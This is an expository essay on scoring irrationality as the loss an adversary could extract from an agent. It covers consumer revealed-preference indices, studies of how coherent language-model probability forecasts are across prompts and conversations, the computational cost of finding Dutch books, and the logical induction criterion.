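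A score of zero does not prove that a household thought about what to buy, because random purchases can also satisfy the axiom, as Echenique and colleagues point out. When they replaced the real purchases with random ones, on average only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated it. Among the real households, though, older, poorer, less educated and smaller ones had higher scores.

### Pumped money as waste

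Nobody was running a money pump on these households. Echenique and colleagues treat the adversary as fictional and take no position on whether real traders exploit such shoppers. The question remains why a loss that nobody collects should count against a household.

Lanier and colleagues have the best answer. Their adversary isn't limited to cycles that violate the axiom. It sells the shopper what she wants in every period and buys the same bundles in whatever order is cheapest. The most it can earn in this way is the total money pump:

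the maximum, over all reorderings σ, of Σₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₜ − *x*σ₍ₜ₎).

Here *x*σ₍ₜ₎ is the bundle the adversary buys in period *t*. Lanier and colleagues prove that this sum equals two other quantities, neither of which involves an adversary.

- The least overspending. Choose a utility function and add up the utility of everything the shopper bought. Her overspending is the difference between what she paid and the smallest sum that would have bought the same total utility. The least overspending is the figure for the utility function that makes this difference smallest.
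- The least wasted quasilinear utility. Quasilinear utility is the value of the goods to the shopper, in money, minus what she pays for them. In each period, compare the highest quasilinear utility available with the amount she got, and add up the gaps. Again, choose the utility function that makes the total smallest.

Suppose the fruit shopper values the first unit of each fruit at 2.50, the second at 1.50 and any further unit at 0.50. In week 1 her best purchase is 2 apples and 1 pear, which are worth 6.50 to her and cost 4, a gain of 2.50. She instead buys 1 apple and 2 pears, which are also worth 6.50 but cost 5, so she gains only 1.50. She wastes 1 in week 1 and, by the same reasoning, another 1 in week 2. Her total waste of 2 equals the amount the adversary could extract, and no other way of valuing the fruit would make her waste smaller.

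Whatever the shopper's tastes, her waste is at least the adversary's profit, because she could have bought her bundles in the adversary's order. She would have ended up with the same goods and saved the amount of that profit. To show that the least waste is no greater than this, suppose the adversary has found the cheapest order. No further reordering can save money, so an older theorem implies that some utility function makes this order the best possible way to shop. Under that utility function, the shopper's waste is exactly the adversary's profit.

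This makes exploitable loss a much better measure of irrationality than the money pump story suggests. The adversary sells the shopper the same bundles she was going to buy, at the prices she was going to pay, so she ends up no poorer. Its profit is the money she could have saved. She wastes that money whether or not there is an adversary, so Hájek's objection that a merely possible adversary is a poor reason to change one's behavior doesn't apply here.

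The total money pump is a lower bound on waste because it is calculated using whichever tastes would make the shopper's waste smallest. Lanier and colleagues show that, in the long run, the average amount pumped approaches her true average waste if she has quasilinear utility, errs only by acting on out-of-date prices, and faces prices that follow a stable pattern.

The argument also assumes that the buyer would have valued each bundle equally in another period. Someone who buys ice cream in July wouldn't necessarily want it in January, even at half the price. Echenique and colleagues tested for this in the supermarket records by comparing purchases of ice cream with purchases of all other food. If changing tastes caused the violations, the index should have been higher between summer and winter than between two seasons when demand for ice cream is low. It was 1.52% between summer and winter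 and 2.16% between winter and spring, so seasonal tastes do not seem to explain the violations.

### A buyer who becomes richer

The equality between pumped money and waste depends on a stricter standard than the revealed preference axiom. Suppose a buyer of a single good buys 1 unit at a price of 1 and later, having become richer, buys 2 units at a price of 2 each. His choices satisfy the axiom. The first purchase doesn't reveal whether he prefers 1 unit to 2, because 2 units would have cost more than he spent. When he later buys 2 units although he could have bought 1, he reveals only that he prefers more of the good. Any utility function that increases with the amount of the good fits both purchases, so Afriat's index is 1 and the older money pump index is 0.

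The total money pump, however, is 1 × (1 − 2) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 1. The adversary buys an extra unit while the price is 1 and sells it to him when the price is 2. He spent 5 in all, so the adversary can extract 20% of his spending, the same share as from the fruit shopper.

The stricter standard, cyclical monotonicity, requires that no reordering of the bundles among the periods would lower the total bill. For a single good, this means never buying more when the price is higher. Purchases meet the standard if and only if they maximise some quasilinear utility function, which implies that a unit of money is worth the same to the agent in every period. Equivalently, they maximise the sum of utilities over all the periods within one overall budget.

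Whether the richer buyer is at fault depends on facts that his purchases don't show, so he gets the same score either way. He wasted 1 if he had all 5 from the start and somewhere to store the good, but he did as well as he could if he had only 1 to spend in the first period and could not borrow.

The fruit shopper does not have this excuse, because she could have reordered her purchases without spending more in any period, and so without a loan or savings. In any cycle that violates the revealed preference axiom, the next bundle in the cycle never costs more than the one bought in that period, and at least once it costs less. As long as her tastes are steady, the money an adversary can extract from such a cycle is waste whatever her income. Any further amount in the total money pump is waste only for an agent that can move money between periods.

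The assumption that money has a steady value is often reasonable. Echenique and colleagues needed it for their test of pricing errors, and they defended it for groceries because people don't drastically change their grocery spending when their income changes. It would also be reasonable for a firm with ready access to credit. It is much less plausible for someone's spending over a whole career.

### Why no index avoids both gaps and jumps

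Suppose a shopper buys five apples at 1 each when a cheese costs 5, revealing that she likes the five apples at least as much as the cheese. On her next trip, she pays 5 for a cheese when five apples would cost 1. The money pump index is 4/10 = 0.40. But Afriat's index is 1, the score for perfect consistency, because even the slightest cut in the first budget makes the cheese unaffordable and removes the violation. Echenique and colleagues construct a case in which Afriat's index is 1 while the money pump index is arbitrarily close to 1.

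If the cheese had cost 5.01 on the first trip, the shopper could not have bought it with the money she spent. She would no longer violate the axiom, so a price change of 0.01 would cut the money pump index from 0.40 to 0. Andrews mentions both problems, the violations that Afriat's index misses and the jumps in the money pump index.

No index can avoid jumps, catch every violation, and give a perfect score to everyone who satisfies the axiom. The shopper satisfies the axiom at every first-trip cheese price above 5 but violates it at exactly 5. If an index gives her a perfect score at every price above 5 and never jumps, it must also give her a perfect score at 5, and so miss the violation. The total money pump catches every violation and doesn't jump, changing only from 4 to 3.99 here, but it assigns a loss to some shoppers who satisfy the axiom, such as the richer buyer.

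Andrews prefers Afriat's index for testing and training language models because drawing prices at random makes exact ties almost impossible, but this does not prevent near ties. At a first-trip cheese price of 4.99, for example, Afriat's index would be 0.998 and the money pump index 0.40. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early language model, averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index in a 2023 experiment, but the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

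Despite these problems, Afriat's index is still by far the most widely used, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), which defends it as a measure of how inefficiently a consumer spends money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that researchers have used it without qualifying their conclusions or discussing its drawbacks.

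### Counting mistakes instead of money

Other indices measure how many choices are inconsistent, regardless of how much money can be extracted. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of an agent's choices that fit a single utility function. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) describes the calculation as finding the smallest number of outliers to remove. The fruit shopper scores one half because either of her two purchases fits a utility function alone, but no single function fits both. She would score the same if the adversary could extract only a penny.

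Ignoring money is an advantage when the choices have no natural price. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses the Houtman–Maks index for survey answers because Afriat's index shrinks every budget towards a fixed point, and it isn't clear what that point would be in a survey.

The swaps index also works without prices, but it distinguishes bad mistakes from slight ones. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester start with a ranking of all the options and count, for each choice, how many available options rank above the one the agent chose. They then add up these counts, weighting each by how often the choice occurs. The index is the smallest total that any ranking gives.

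They show that such indices can disagree even about very simple agents. Imagine two agents who both rank tea above coffee and coffee above water, and who follow this ranking in 99% of their choices. Of the choices that follow it, 70% are between tea and coffee, and 10% each are between tea and water, between coffee and water, and among all three. In the remaining 1%, both agents face all three drinks and make a mistake. The first takes water and the second takes coffee.

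| Index (higher means less consistent) | Agent who takes water | Agent who takes coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps index | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Share of choices to remove (Houtman–Maks) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Frequency of conflicting pairs of choices | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The swaps index ranks the water-drinker as less consistent, because taking water passes over two better drinks. Removing choices gives a tie. Counting conflicting pairs reverses the order, because taking coffee over tea conflicts with the many times the agent chose tea over coffee. The swaps index seems to get this case right. But it counts only how many better options the agent passed over, so it scores passing over two slightly better options as worse than passing over one much better option. Where prices are available, measuring the loss in money avoids this problem.

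Disagreements also occur with real data. In the supermarket study, the correlation between the money pump index and the waste implied by Afriat's index was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases but only 0.52 for cycles of four, as expected if Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in a cycle. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain on two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The money pump index had a rank correlation of 0.89 with Afriat's index, but its correlation with the Houtman–Maks index was only 0.58.

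de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, compared Afriat's index with one of their own, which measures how badly a consumer would have to misjudge relative prices for the choices to be optimal. They used investment choices by 1,182 adults, each of whom faced 25 budgets. In 15% of all pairs of people, the two indices disagreed about who was the more rational. That is a modest rate for comparing large groups, but it is high enough to make a verdict on any two individuals doubtful.

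A person's consistency score depends more on which choices are scored than on which index is used. Chen and colleagues also gave their 1,055 shoppers 22 investment decisions with real money at stake. Whether they used the money pump index, Afriat's index, the Houtman–Maks index or a fourth index, they found no meaningful correlation between a person's consistency in the shop and in the experiment. Noise may be part of the reason, since at the usual 5% level they could distinguish the purchases of only 23% of the shoppers from random ones, compared with 77% in the experiment. But scores from different tasks within a second experiment were correlated, so consistency may be several skills instead of one. A person's score on one set of choices is therefore a poor guide to how much money an adversary could extract from that person elsewhere.

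## How the score depends on the bets offered

Like scores for purchases, scores for credences depend on the questions asked, which here are the propositions the agent has to price.

Exploitable loss is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to size that an adversary can achieve with the bets the event set allows. Adding a proposition to the set leaves all of those bets available, so exploitable loss may rise but cannot fall. This holds for all six normalisations, since a bet of size zero on the new proposition adds nothing to the total size.

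One can therefore compare two agents only if both have priced the same propositions, and even then a different list of propositions may reverse the ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben have these credences and are scored by the neutral/sum normalisation.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Credence in no rain | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Credence in rain with wind | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Credence in rain without wind | 0.25 | 0.50 |
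| Score on rain and no rain only | 0.05 | 0 |
| Score on all four propositions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On the short list, Ana is incoherent and Ben is not. But Ben will pay a total of 0.80 for two bets, one on rain with wind and one on rain without wind. He will also sell the bet on rain for 0.50, although it pays the same as those two together. The adversary can stake a third of a unit on each of the three bets and keep 0.10 whatever the weather.

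Adding a proposition does not always raise the score. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain already trades bets on no rain at two prices, 0.60 directly and 0.40 through the bet on rain. If it must also price "a dry day", any price between 0.40 and 0.60 leaves its score at 0.10. Schervish and colleagues derive such ranges and find that the more incoherent an agent already is, the more room there can be for further mistakes that don't raise its score.

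### Better bets against the same habit

Even when the set of events is fixed, an investigator who tries only a few bets may miss the ones that exploit the agent most. Schervish and colleagues illustrate this with a statistician who always tests at the 5% level when deciding whether a quantity is 0 or 1. Preferring one test to another amounts to a bet, even though the statistician quotes no odds. The table compares the 5% test with two alternatives.

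| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Test | Chance of error if the quantity is 0 | Chance of error if the quantity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Suppose each error costs 1. With a standard deviation of 1, choosing the 5% test over the 10% test saves 0.05 on average if the quantity is 0 and costs 0.13 if it is 1. That is the same as buying a bet on 0 for 0.13/0.18, or about 0.722. With a standard deviation of 2, choosing the 5% test over the 1% test costs 0.04 on average if the quantity is 0 and saves 0.09 if it is 1, which is the same as selling a bet on 0 for about 0.698. The adversary scales both trades to a payout of 1 and keeps the difference of 0.024. Dividing this by the sum of the agent's largest possible losses on the two trades, 1.024, gives a score of about 0.024.

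The adversary can do better than these trades by offering tests whose risks are closer and closer to 5%. The statistician's buying price then rises towards 0.76 and the selling price falls towards 0.67. These limits give the score of 0.083 mentioned earlier, about three and a half times the score from the first pair of trades. A score based on whatever bets an investigator happened to try is therefore only a lower bound.

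Changing the question can also lower the 5% habit's score from 0.083 to 0. Suppose the statistician has to decide whether the quantity is exactly 0 or has any other value, and uses the standard two-sided test at the 5% level. Schervish and colleagues prove that no finite set of trades between tests then guarantees a loss. A value very close to 0 produces almost the same data as 0 itself, so a test that rejects 0 less often when 0 is true also rejects it less often when the true value is very close to 0, where rejecting would be correct. Any package of trades that loses the statistician money at 0 therefore makes money at values very close to it.

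### Fifteen language models and fourteen events

Andrews and Sarkar's study of share-price forecasts shows how much these choices matter. They drew 100 cases from late 2025, each covering one stock on one day. For each case they gave a language model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. On this scale the next day's return must fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. The basic event set contains the 14 combinations of these ranges that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, to imitate questions from unconnected users. With all the variations, they made 365,100 queries to 15 models.

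The score can miss an inconsistency if some combinations of bets are left out. In the example given earlier, a model's forecasts for two narrow ranges added up to less than its forecast for the wide range made up of both. Any two of these three forecasts are consistent with each other, so the adversary can secure its profit of 0.011 per unit staked only if it can bet on all three.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average score, 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. Since the score is a distance, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would have meant moving at least one of the fourteen by about 20 percentage points in an average case. The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the models'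 averages ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and accuracy still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be distinguished by coherence but only 32 by accuracy. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures do not describe the best models now available.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using GPT-OSS-120B throughout. They showed it two stocks at once and asked about the 14 events for each, plus 16 joint events, such as both returns falling below −1. Without the joint events, the score for the two stocks together was the worse of their separate scores, because forecasts about one stock do not logically constrain forecasts about the other. Adding the joint events raised the average score by 0.0024, more than the model's score in the basic experiment. Adding events could not have lowered the score, so only the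 size of the increase is informative.

A comparison of eight-event lists tested whether the logical connections between events mattered or only the number of questions. Every list contained the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In a "linked" list, the joint events were all the ways one of those ranges could combine with the other stock's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In a "dispersed" list, each joint event belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The linked lists scored about 0.001 higher. A similar comparison for one stock over two days gave a difference of 0.002. A long list of loosely related questions can therefore be an easier test than a short list of closely related ones.

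How the forecast was requested mattered at least as much. Andrews and Sarkar added a remark from the person requesting it, such as having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven remarks raised the score, and some raised it about tenfold. Two of the worst were an expression of optimism and an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling could raise the score by pulling every answer a little towards 70%. An event at 0.30 and its opposite at 0.70 might then become 0.34 and 0.70, which no longer add up to 1.

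Relevant information could also make the model do worse. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the score. Giving it a procedure for using those frequencies raised the score, as did giving it a news headline about the company. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions and averaging them helped only modestly.

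When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in a single query, the score fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. So the same model, asked about the same fourteen events, was either nearly coherent or ten times as incoherent as usual, depending on how the questions were asked. That range is at least as wide as the hundredfold range between the fifteen models. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they have not shown that the models would keep their ranking if the questions were asked another way.

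### Whose incoherence is it?

Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern with forecasts of political and economic events. They wrote 30 groups of questions, ten for each of three requirements: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, a narrower event should not be more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every model and requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When they asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, broke a requirement in only one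 of the 30 groups.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers, but that nothing persistent connects one conversation with another. This makes it unclear whether the score describes a single conversation or the model across all its conversations. The better models are close to coherent within a single conversation but not across conversations.

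Which agent to score depends on who would bear the loss. An adversary can open two conversations, sell a bet in one and buy it back for less in the other, and whoever is answerable for the model's bets pays the difference. That person should use the score across conversations. The score within a conversation matters more to a scientist who works through a problem with a model in one long exchange, which is the use that Filbry and colleagues have in mind. But a low score within a conversation does not show that the model had settled beliefs beforehand. A model that has just given an event a probability of 35% can price the opposite event coherently by subtracting 35% from 100%, and it might give a different pair of probabilities in a new conversation that began with the opposite event.

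The score can also depend on how the bets are worded. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested four small language models on statements about topics such as capitals, rivers and mountains. Within one question format, the median score over several kinds of logical relation never exceeded 0.024. But when the adversary could buy a bet in a Russian yes-or-no format and sell it in an English true-or-false format, or the reverse, its average guaranteed profit per unit staked was 0.15 against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest.

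One possible defence of the models is that wording is evidence. Suppose half the documents in a model's training text assert some claim and half deny it, and that 60% of the documents asserting it are written formally, compared with 40% of those denying it. The probability that the text continues with an assertion is then 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A model that predicts text perfectly will give exactly these answers, and the adversary can still buy a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6.

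Dragonevskiy replies that the person who asks the question chooses its style, and that this choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. That seems right for a change of language or answer format. The model's two answers are good predictions of what different authors would write, but they cannot both be its credence in the claim.

The reply works only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Filbry and colleagues treat "block" and "strike down" as equivalent in a question about whether courts will act against restrictions on postal voting. Qwen 2.5 gave a probability of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down", which they count as a violation. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so these answers may be coherent.

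Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter standard, under which bets show an agent to be incoherent only if they would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. Overpriced bets on "rain" and "not rain" meet this standard, because one claim denies the other whatever "rain" means. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Bets at these probabilities guarantee a loss only because "reach four figures" means "reach at least 1,000", so they would not show incoherence by Mahtani's standard.

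Andrews, by contrast, would count violations that arise from paraphrase when training and testing language models. He would, however, give the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is not clear that forecasts made in different roles should agree. Both views are reasonable because Mahtani's standard is meant to isolate faults of logic, while Andrews's also covers what an adversary can exploit, which includes any two wordings that are certain to pay out together but that the agent prices differently.

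### Ten separate consistency checks

Another approach tests one logical relation at a time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built small groups of related questions from prediction markets and news articles, asked a model each question separately, and applied ten checks to the answers. They compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that violated the check more also forecast less accurately. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on the prediction-market questions.

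| What the forecasts must satisfy | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation with error, market questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
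| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule extended to three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

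When consistency was measured only by the check on opposites, more consistent models forecast better on one set of questions and worse on the other. Checks that involve conditional probabilities tracked accuracy much more closely on both sets. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they note that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting, so the exact correlations deserve little weight and are less useful than the differences between the checks.

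Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency as a guaranteed profit, but against a different kind of market. The adversary pays nothing up front and moves the price of each proposition. If the proposition turns out true, the adversary earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one. If it turns out false, the adversary earns the same difference for the price of the opposite. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in two opposites miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as do credences of 0.89 and 0.01, and neutral/sum scores both pairs at 0.05. The logarithmic market scores them at about 0.010 and 0.057 respectively, because near 0 or 1 a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. Paleka and colleagues counted a group of forecasts as a failure if the profit reached 0.01.

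Checking small groups of forecasts separately can miss faults that a joint test would find. Suppose at most one of three candidates can win, and an agent gives each a 0.5 chance. Any two of these credences are coherent, since they add up to 1. But all three add up to 1.5, and an adversary who can bet on all three together gets a score of 0.17. Andrews and Sarkar use a joint test, which finds any fault within the forecasts it covers but can miss faults that involve other forecasts.

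An agent can also pass one check and fail another. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini, an earlier OpenAI model, for forecasts on a question and a logically related one, then adjusted the first forecast until the two were consistent. Adjusting forecasts to fit the opposite question made them more consistent on the check for opposites, and using paraphrases likewise helped on the check for paraphrases. Neither adjustment reliably improved results on the other checks or made the forecasts more accurate.

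### Deciding which bets should count

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same list of questions. Paleka and colleagues published a list of 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Scores on a common list can be compared, but they still depend on how broad the list is. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, paraphrases and weighted averages. The same forecaster would score 0.25 on Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen events, worse than the average of any model they tested, because its forecasts for the four ranges add up to 2.

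No list is complete, either. The fourteen events cover everything one can ask about four ranges, but adding a second stock divides each range into four more. Developers may also train their models on a public list, and the repair experiment suggests that improvement on the listed checks need not extend to others. Andrews suggests letting a second model propose new problems based on earlier results. This would make a list harder to learn, but the scores would no longer be comparable if the second model tailored its problems to each agent. Drawing new questions at random by a published method would, for the most part, keep the questions hard to learn and the scores comparable.

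The score could also give more weight to bets the agent is likely to meet. Paleka and colleagues do a rough version of this. They had a language model rate how relevant 2,000 pairs of questions were to each other, and kept the 200 most relevant for each check. This removed odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

The score itself can also be weighted. Each proposition gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 according to how often it comes up, and a unit bet on it counts as 1/*w* units towards the limit on the total stake. By the same argument as before, the score becomes the largest weighted gap between the agent's credences and the coherent credences that make this gap smallest. Adding a proposition still cannot lower the score, but it can no longer raise the score above that proposition's weight. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and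 0.6 in no rain also has a credence of 0.5 in an obscure theorem. Without weights, the theorem raises the agent's score from 0.10 to 0.50. If rain and no rain have a weight of 1 and the theorem has a weight of 0.02, the score stays at 0.10.

This answers the complaint that an investigator can make anyone look irrational by asking enough obscure questions. But it also makes the score depend on the agent's surroundings as well as its beliefs. Two models with identical credences would receive different scores if one answered questions about the weather and the other answered questions about mathematics. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how exposed each model is, but not if it is meant to measure how coherent each model is.

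The remaining option is to report several scores instead of one. Dragonevskiy's largest model had a median score of zero on statements about capitals and about which of two people was older, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The median over all the relations tested was close to zero, so that figure alone hid the model's worst faults. The breakdown also suggests that uncertainty explains the incoherence, since the model was incoherent about the comparisons it was unsure of.

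In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) similarly broke preferences down into six separate indices, based on twelve models' choices between investments. The models almost always ranked investments in a consistent order, so a test for circular preferences alone would have found very little. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts affected choices mainly when the model was nearly indifferent.

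A set of scores often doesn't rank two agents, because each does better on some of the scores. This isn't a disadvantage when the aim is to find and correct faults. Ana needs to make her credences in opposites add up to 1, and Ben needs to make his credences in the two kinds of rain add up to his credence in rain. But someone choosing between two models still has to decide how much each kind of fault matters, which depends on the bets the chosen model is likely to face.

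## How the score depends on the adversary's knowledge and computing power

Exploitable loss assumes an adversary who always finds the best bets on the list. The adversary knows every price the agent would accept and every logical relation between the events. It can search any number of combinations of bets, pays no fees, and has no rivals who might undercut it. No real bookmaker has all these advantages, so an agent with a high score may never be exploited to that extent. Some of the advantages matter much more than others.

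### The work of finding the best bets

The linear program that computes the score has one constraint for every possible outcome. Andrews and Sarkar's program was small because they divided a share's return into four ranges, which gave only four outcomes. Fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions give 2⁵⁰ outcomes, about a quadrillion, and each further question doubles the number.

There may be no general way round this. Checking whether a list of credences is coherent is NP-complete, a result that Dragonevskiy credits to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) and to Pitowsky (1991). NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Suppose an agent is certain that next year's school timetable will meet each of 200 requirements. Its credences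 are coherent if and only if some timetable meets all 200, so a fast general test for coherence could also quickly determine whether any such set of requirements can be met.

An adversary could hold a Dutch book without knowing it. It could sell the agent 200 bets at a price of 1 each, one on each requirement, with each bet paying 1 if its requirement is met. If no timetable can meet every requirement, the agent is certain to lose at least 1, but the adversary can be sure of this only after ruling out every timetable. The agent would have the same difficulty discovering its own mistake. These are worst cases, though, and a long list is easy to check if it splits into small groups of related events.

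Scores for purchases can be hard to compute for a different reason, which is the number of possible cycles. The 26 periods in the supermarket records allow more than 10²⁵. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) proves that the mean and median money pump indices are computationally hard. An economist may want these averages, but an adversary wants only the most profitable trades. The same paper proves that the highest index over all cycles is quick to compute. The total money pump is also quick to compute, using a linear program from Lanier and colleagues with one constraint for each ordered pair of periods, or 650 for 26 periods. The objection that no adversary could do the calculations therefore has force against scores for credences but very little against scores for purchases.

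### An adversary limited to a few propositions

Dragonevskiy deals with the problem by limiting the adversary to sets of at most *k* propositions, linked by a rule of logic. Pairs are enough to compare a claim with its negation, and triples are enough to test whether the agent treats "higher than" as transitive among three mountains. The agent's score is how far its least coherent set is from coherence. A thousand propositions contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Checking them all is a lot of work but feasible, since each set needs only a tiny linear program.

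The limited adversary misses any inconsistency that takes more than *k* propositions to expose. The agent that gave each of three candidates a 0.5 chance, although at most one could win, scores 0 against an adversary that can bet on only two of them and 0.17 against one that can bet on all three.

A fault that shows up only when all *n* propositions are considered together cannot score more than 1/*n*. If the agent's credences in any *n* − 1 of the propositions are coherent, then for each proposition some coherent list matches the agent's credences in all the others. The average of these *n* lists is also coherent, and it differs from the agent's credence in each proposition by at most 1/*n*. The agent with the three candidates therefore could not have scored above one third.

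A limited adversary can still miss larger faults. Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 in each of 100 horses winning a race. Any three of these credences add up to 1, so an adversary limited to three bets gets a score of 0. With four bets it can get 0.08, and with all 100 it gets 0.32, because the agent pays more than 33 for bets that together return 1. Dragonevskiy proves that the score never falls as *k* increases, but a score of 0 at one level puts no useful limit on the score at much higher levels.

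Even the limited adversary has to know which propositions are related. Dragonevskiy also tried a small neural network that was not given this information. It divided its stake among four sets of bets on related claims and four decoys, using only the prices and surface features such as negation words and shared vocabulary. With training, the share of its stake on the real sets rose from about half to 75%. The network still needed information about the true relations, but it got this through the rewards it received in training.

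### Logical facts the agent has not worked out

Mathematics determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but an agent that has not calculated the digit might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. By de Finetti's standard these credences are badly incoherent, because only one outcome is possible. An adversary who has calculated the digit can buy a bet on the correct digit for 0.10 and be certain to collect 1. The agent's neutral/sum score is 0.90, nine times that of the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

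Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, agree with Ellery Eells's earlier criticism that this standard is implausibly strong. The adversary needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so an agent must know all of logic to be safe from exploitation.

The same would happen with the weather if the scoring were equally harsh. An adversary who knew that it would rain tomorrow could make a certain profit from an agent with credence 0.5 in rain. That profit doesn't count against the agent, because a dry day is still on the list of possible outcomes and the adversary would lose money if it stayed dry. The same rule can apply to logical facts if an outcome stays on the list until somebody has ruled it out. While all ten digits remain on the list, credences of 0.1 in each are coherent and score 0. An agent with credence 0.2 in each would still score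 0.10, because it ought to know that the digit has only one value.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to test an agent that reasons about mathematics over an unlimited number of days. Each day the agent posts prices for mathematical statements, and the adversary can buy or sell bets at those prices. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. To value the adversary's bets on a given day, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false that fits elementary logic and the theorems published so far. This gives a range of possible values for the adversary's total winnings.

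The adversary exploits the agent if these values, taken over all the days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient adversary exploits it. An adversary is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

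Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and the adversary buys one bet on it every day. Until the theorem prover publishes a proof, the adversary might lose everything it has paid. After that, each bet is worth 1, so the adversary gains 0.50 a day without limit and the agent fails.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can pass. Each day, their program combines a growing number of adversaries into one and searches for prices at which this combined adversary has nothing to gain. Such prices might not exist if an adversary could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50, an adversary could buy it below 0.50 and sell it at any other price. They therefore require the amounts traded to change continuously with the prices, so an adversary that buys at one price and sells at another must do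 neither at some price in between.

The prices of any agent that meets the criterion converge to coherent values. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the agent also learns to give a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that a digit far into the expansion is a 7. The criterion therefore permits this credence, which de Finetti's standard rules out.

An agent can pass and still be incoherent every day. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct prices only finitely many statements above zero each day, so it always prices infinitely many tautologies at 0. An unlimited adversary could buy one of these for nothing and collect 1, which gives the program a neutral/sum score of 1, the worst possible, every day. An efficient adversary can't profit from such mistakes forever, because the program learns to give high prices to any series of theorems that the adversary can write down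 quickly, often long before anyone could prove them.

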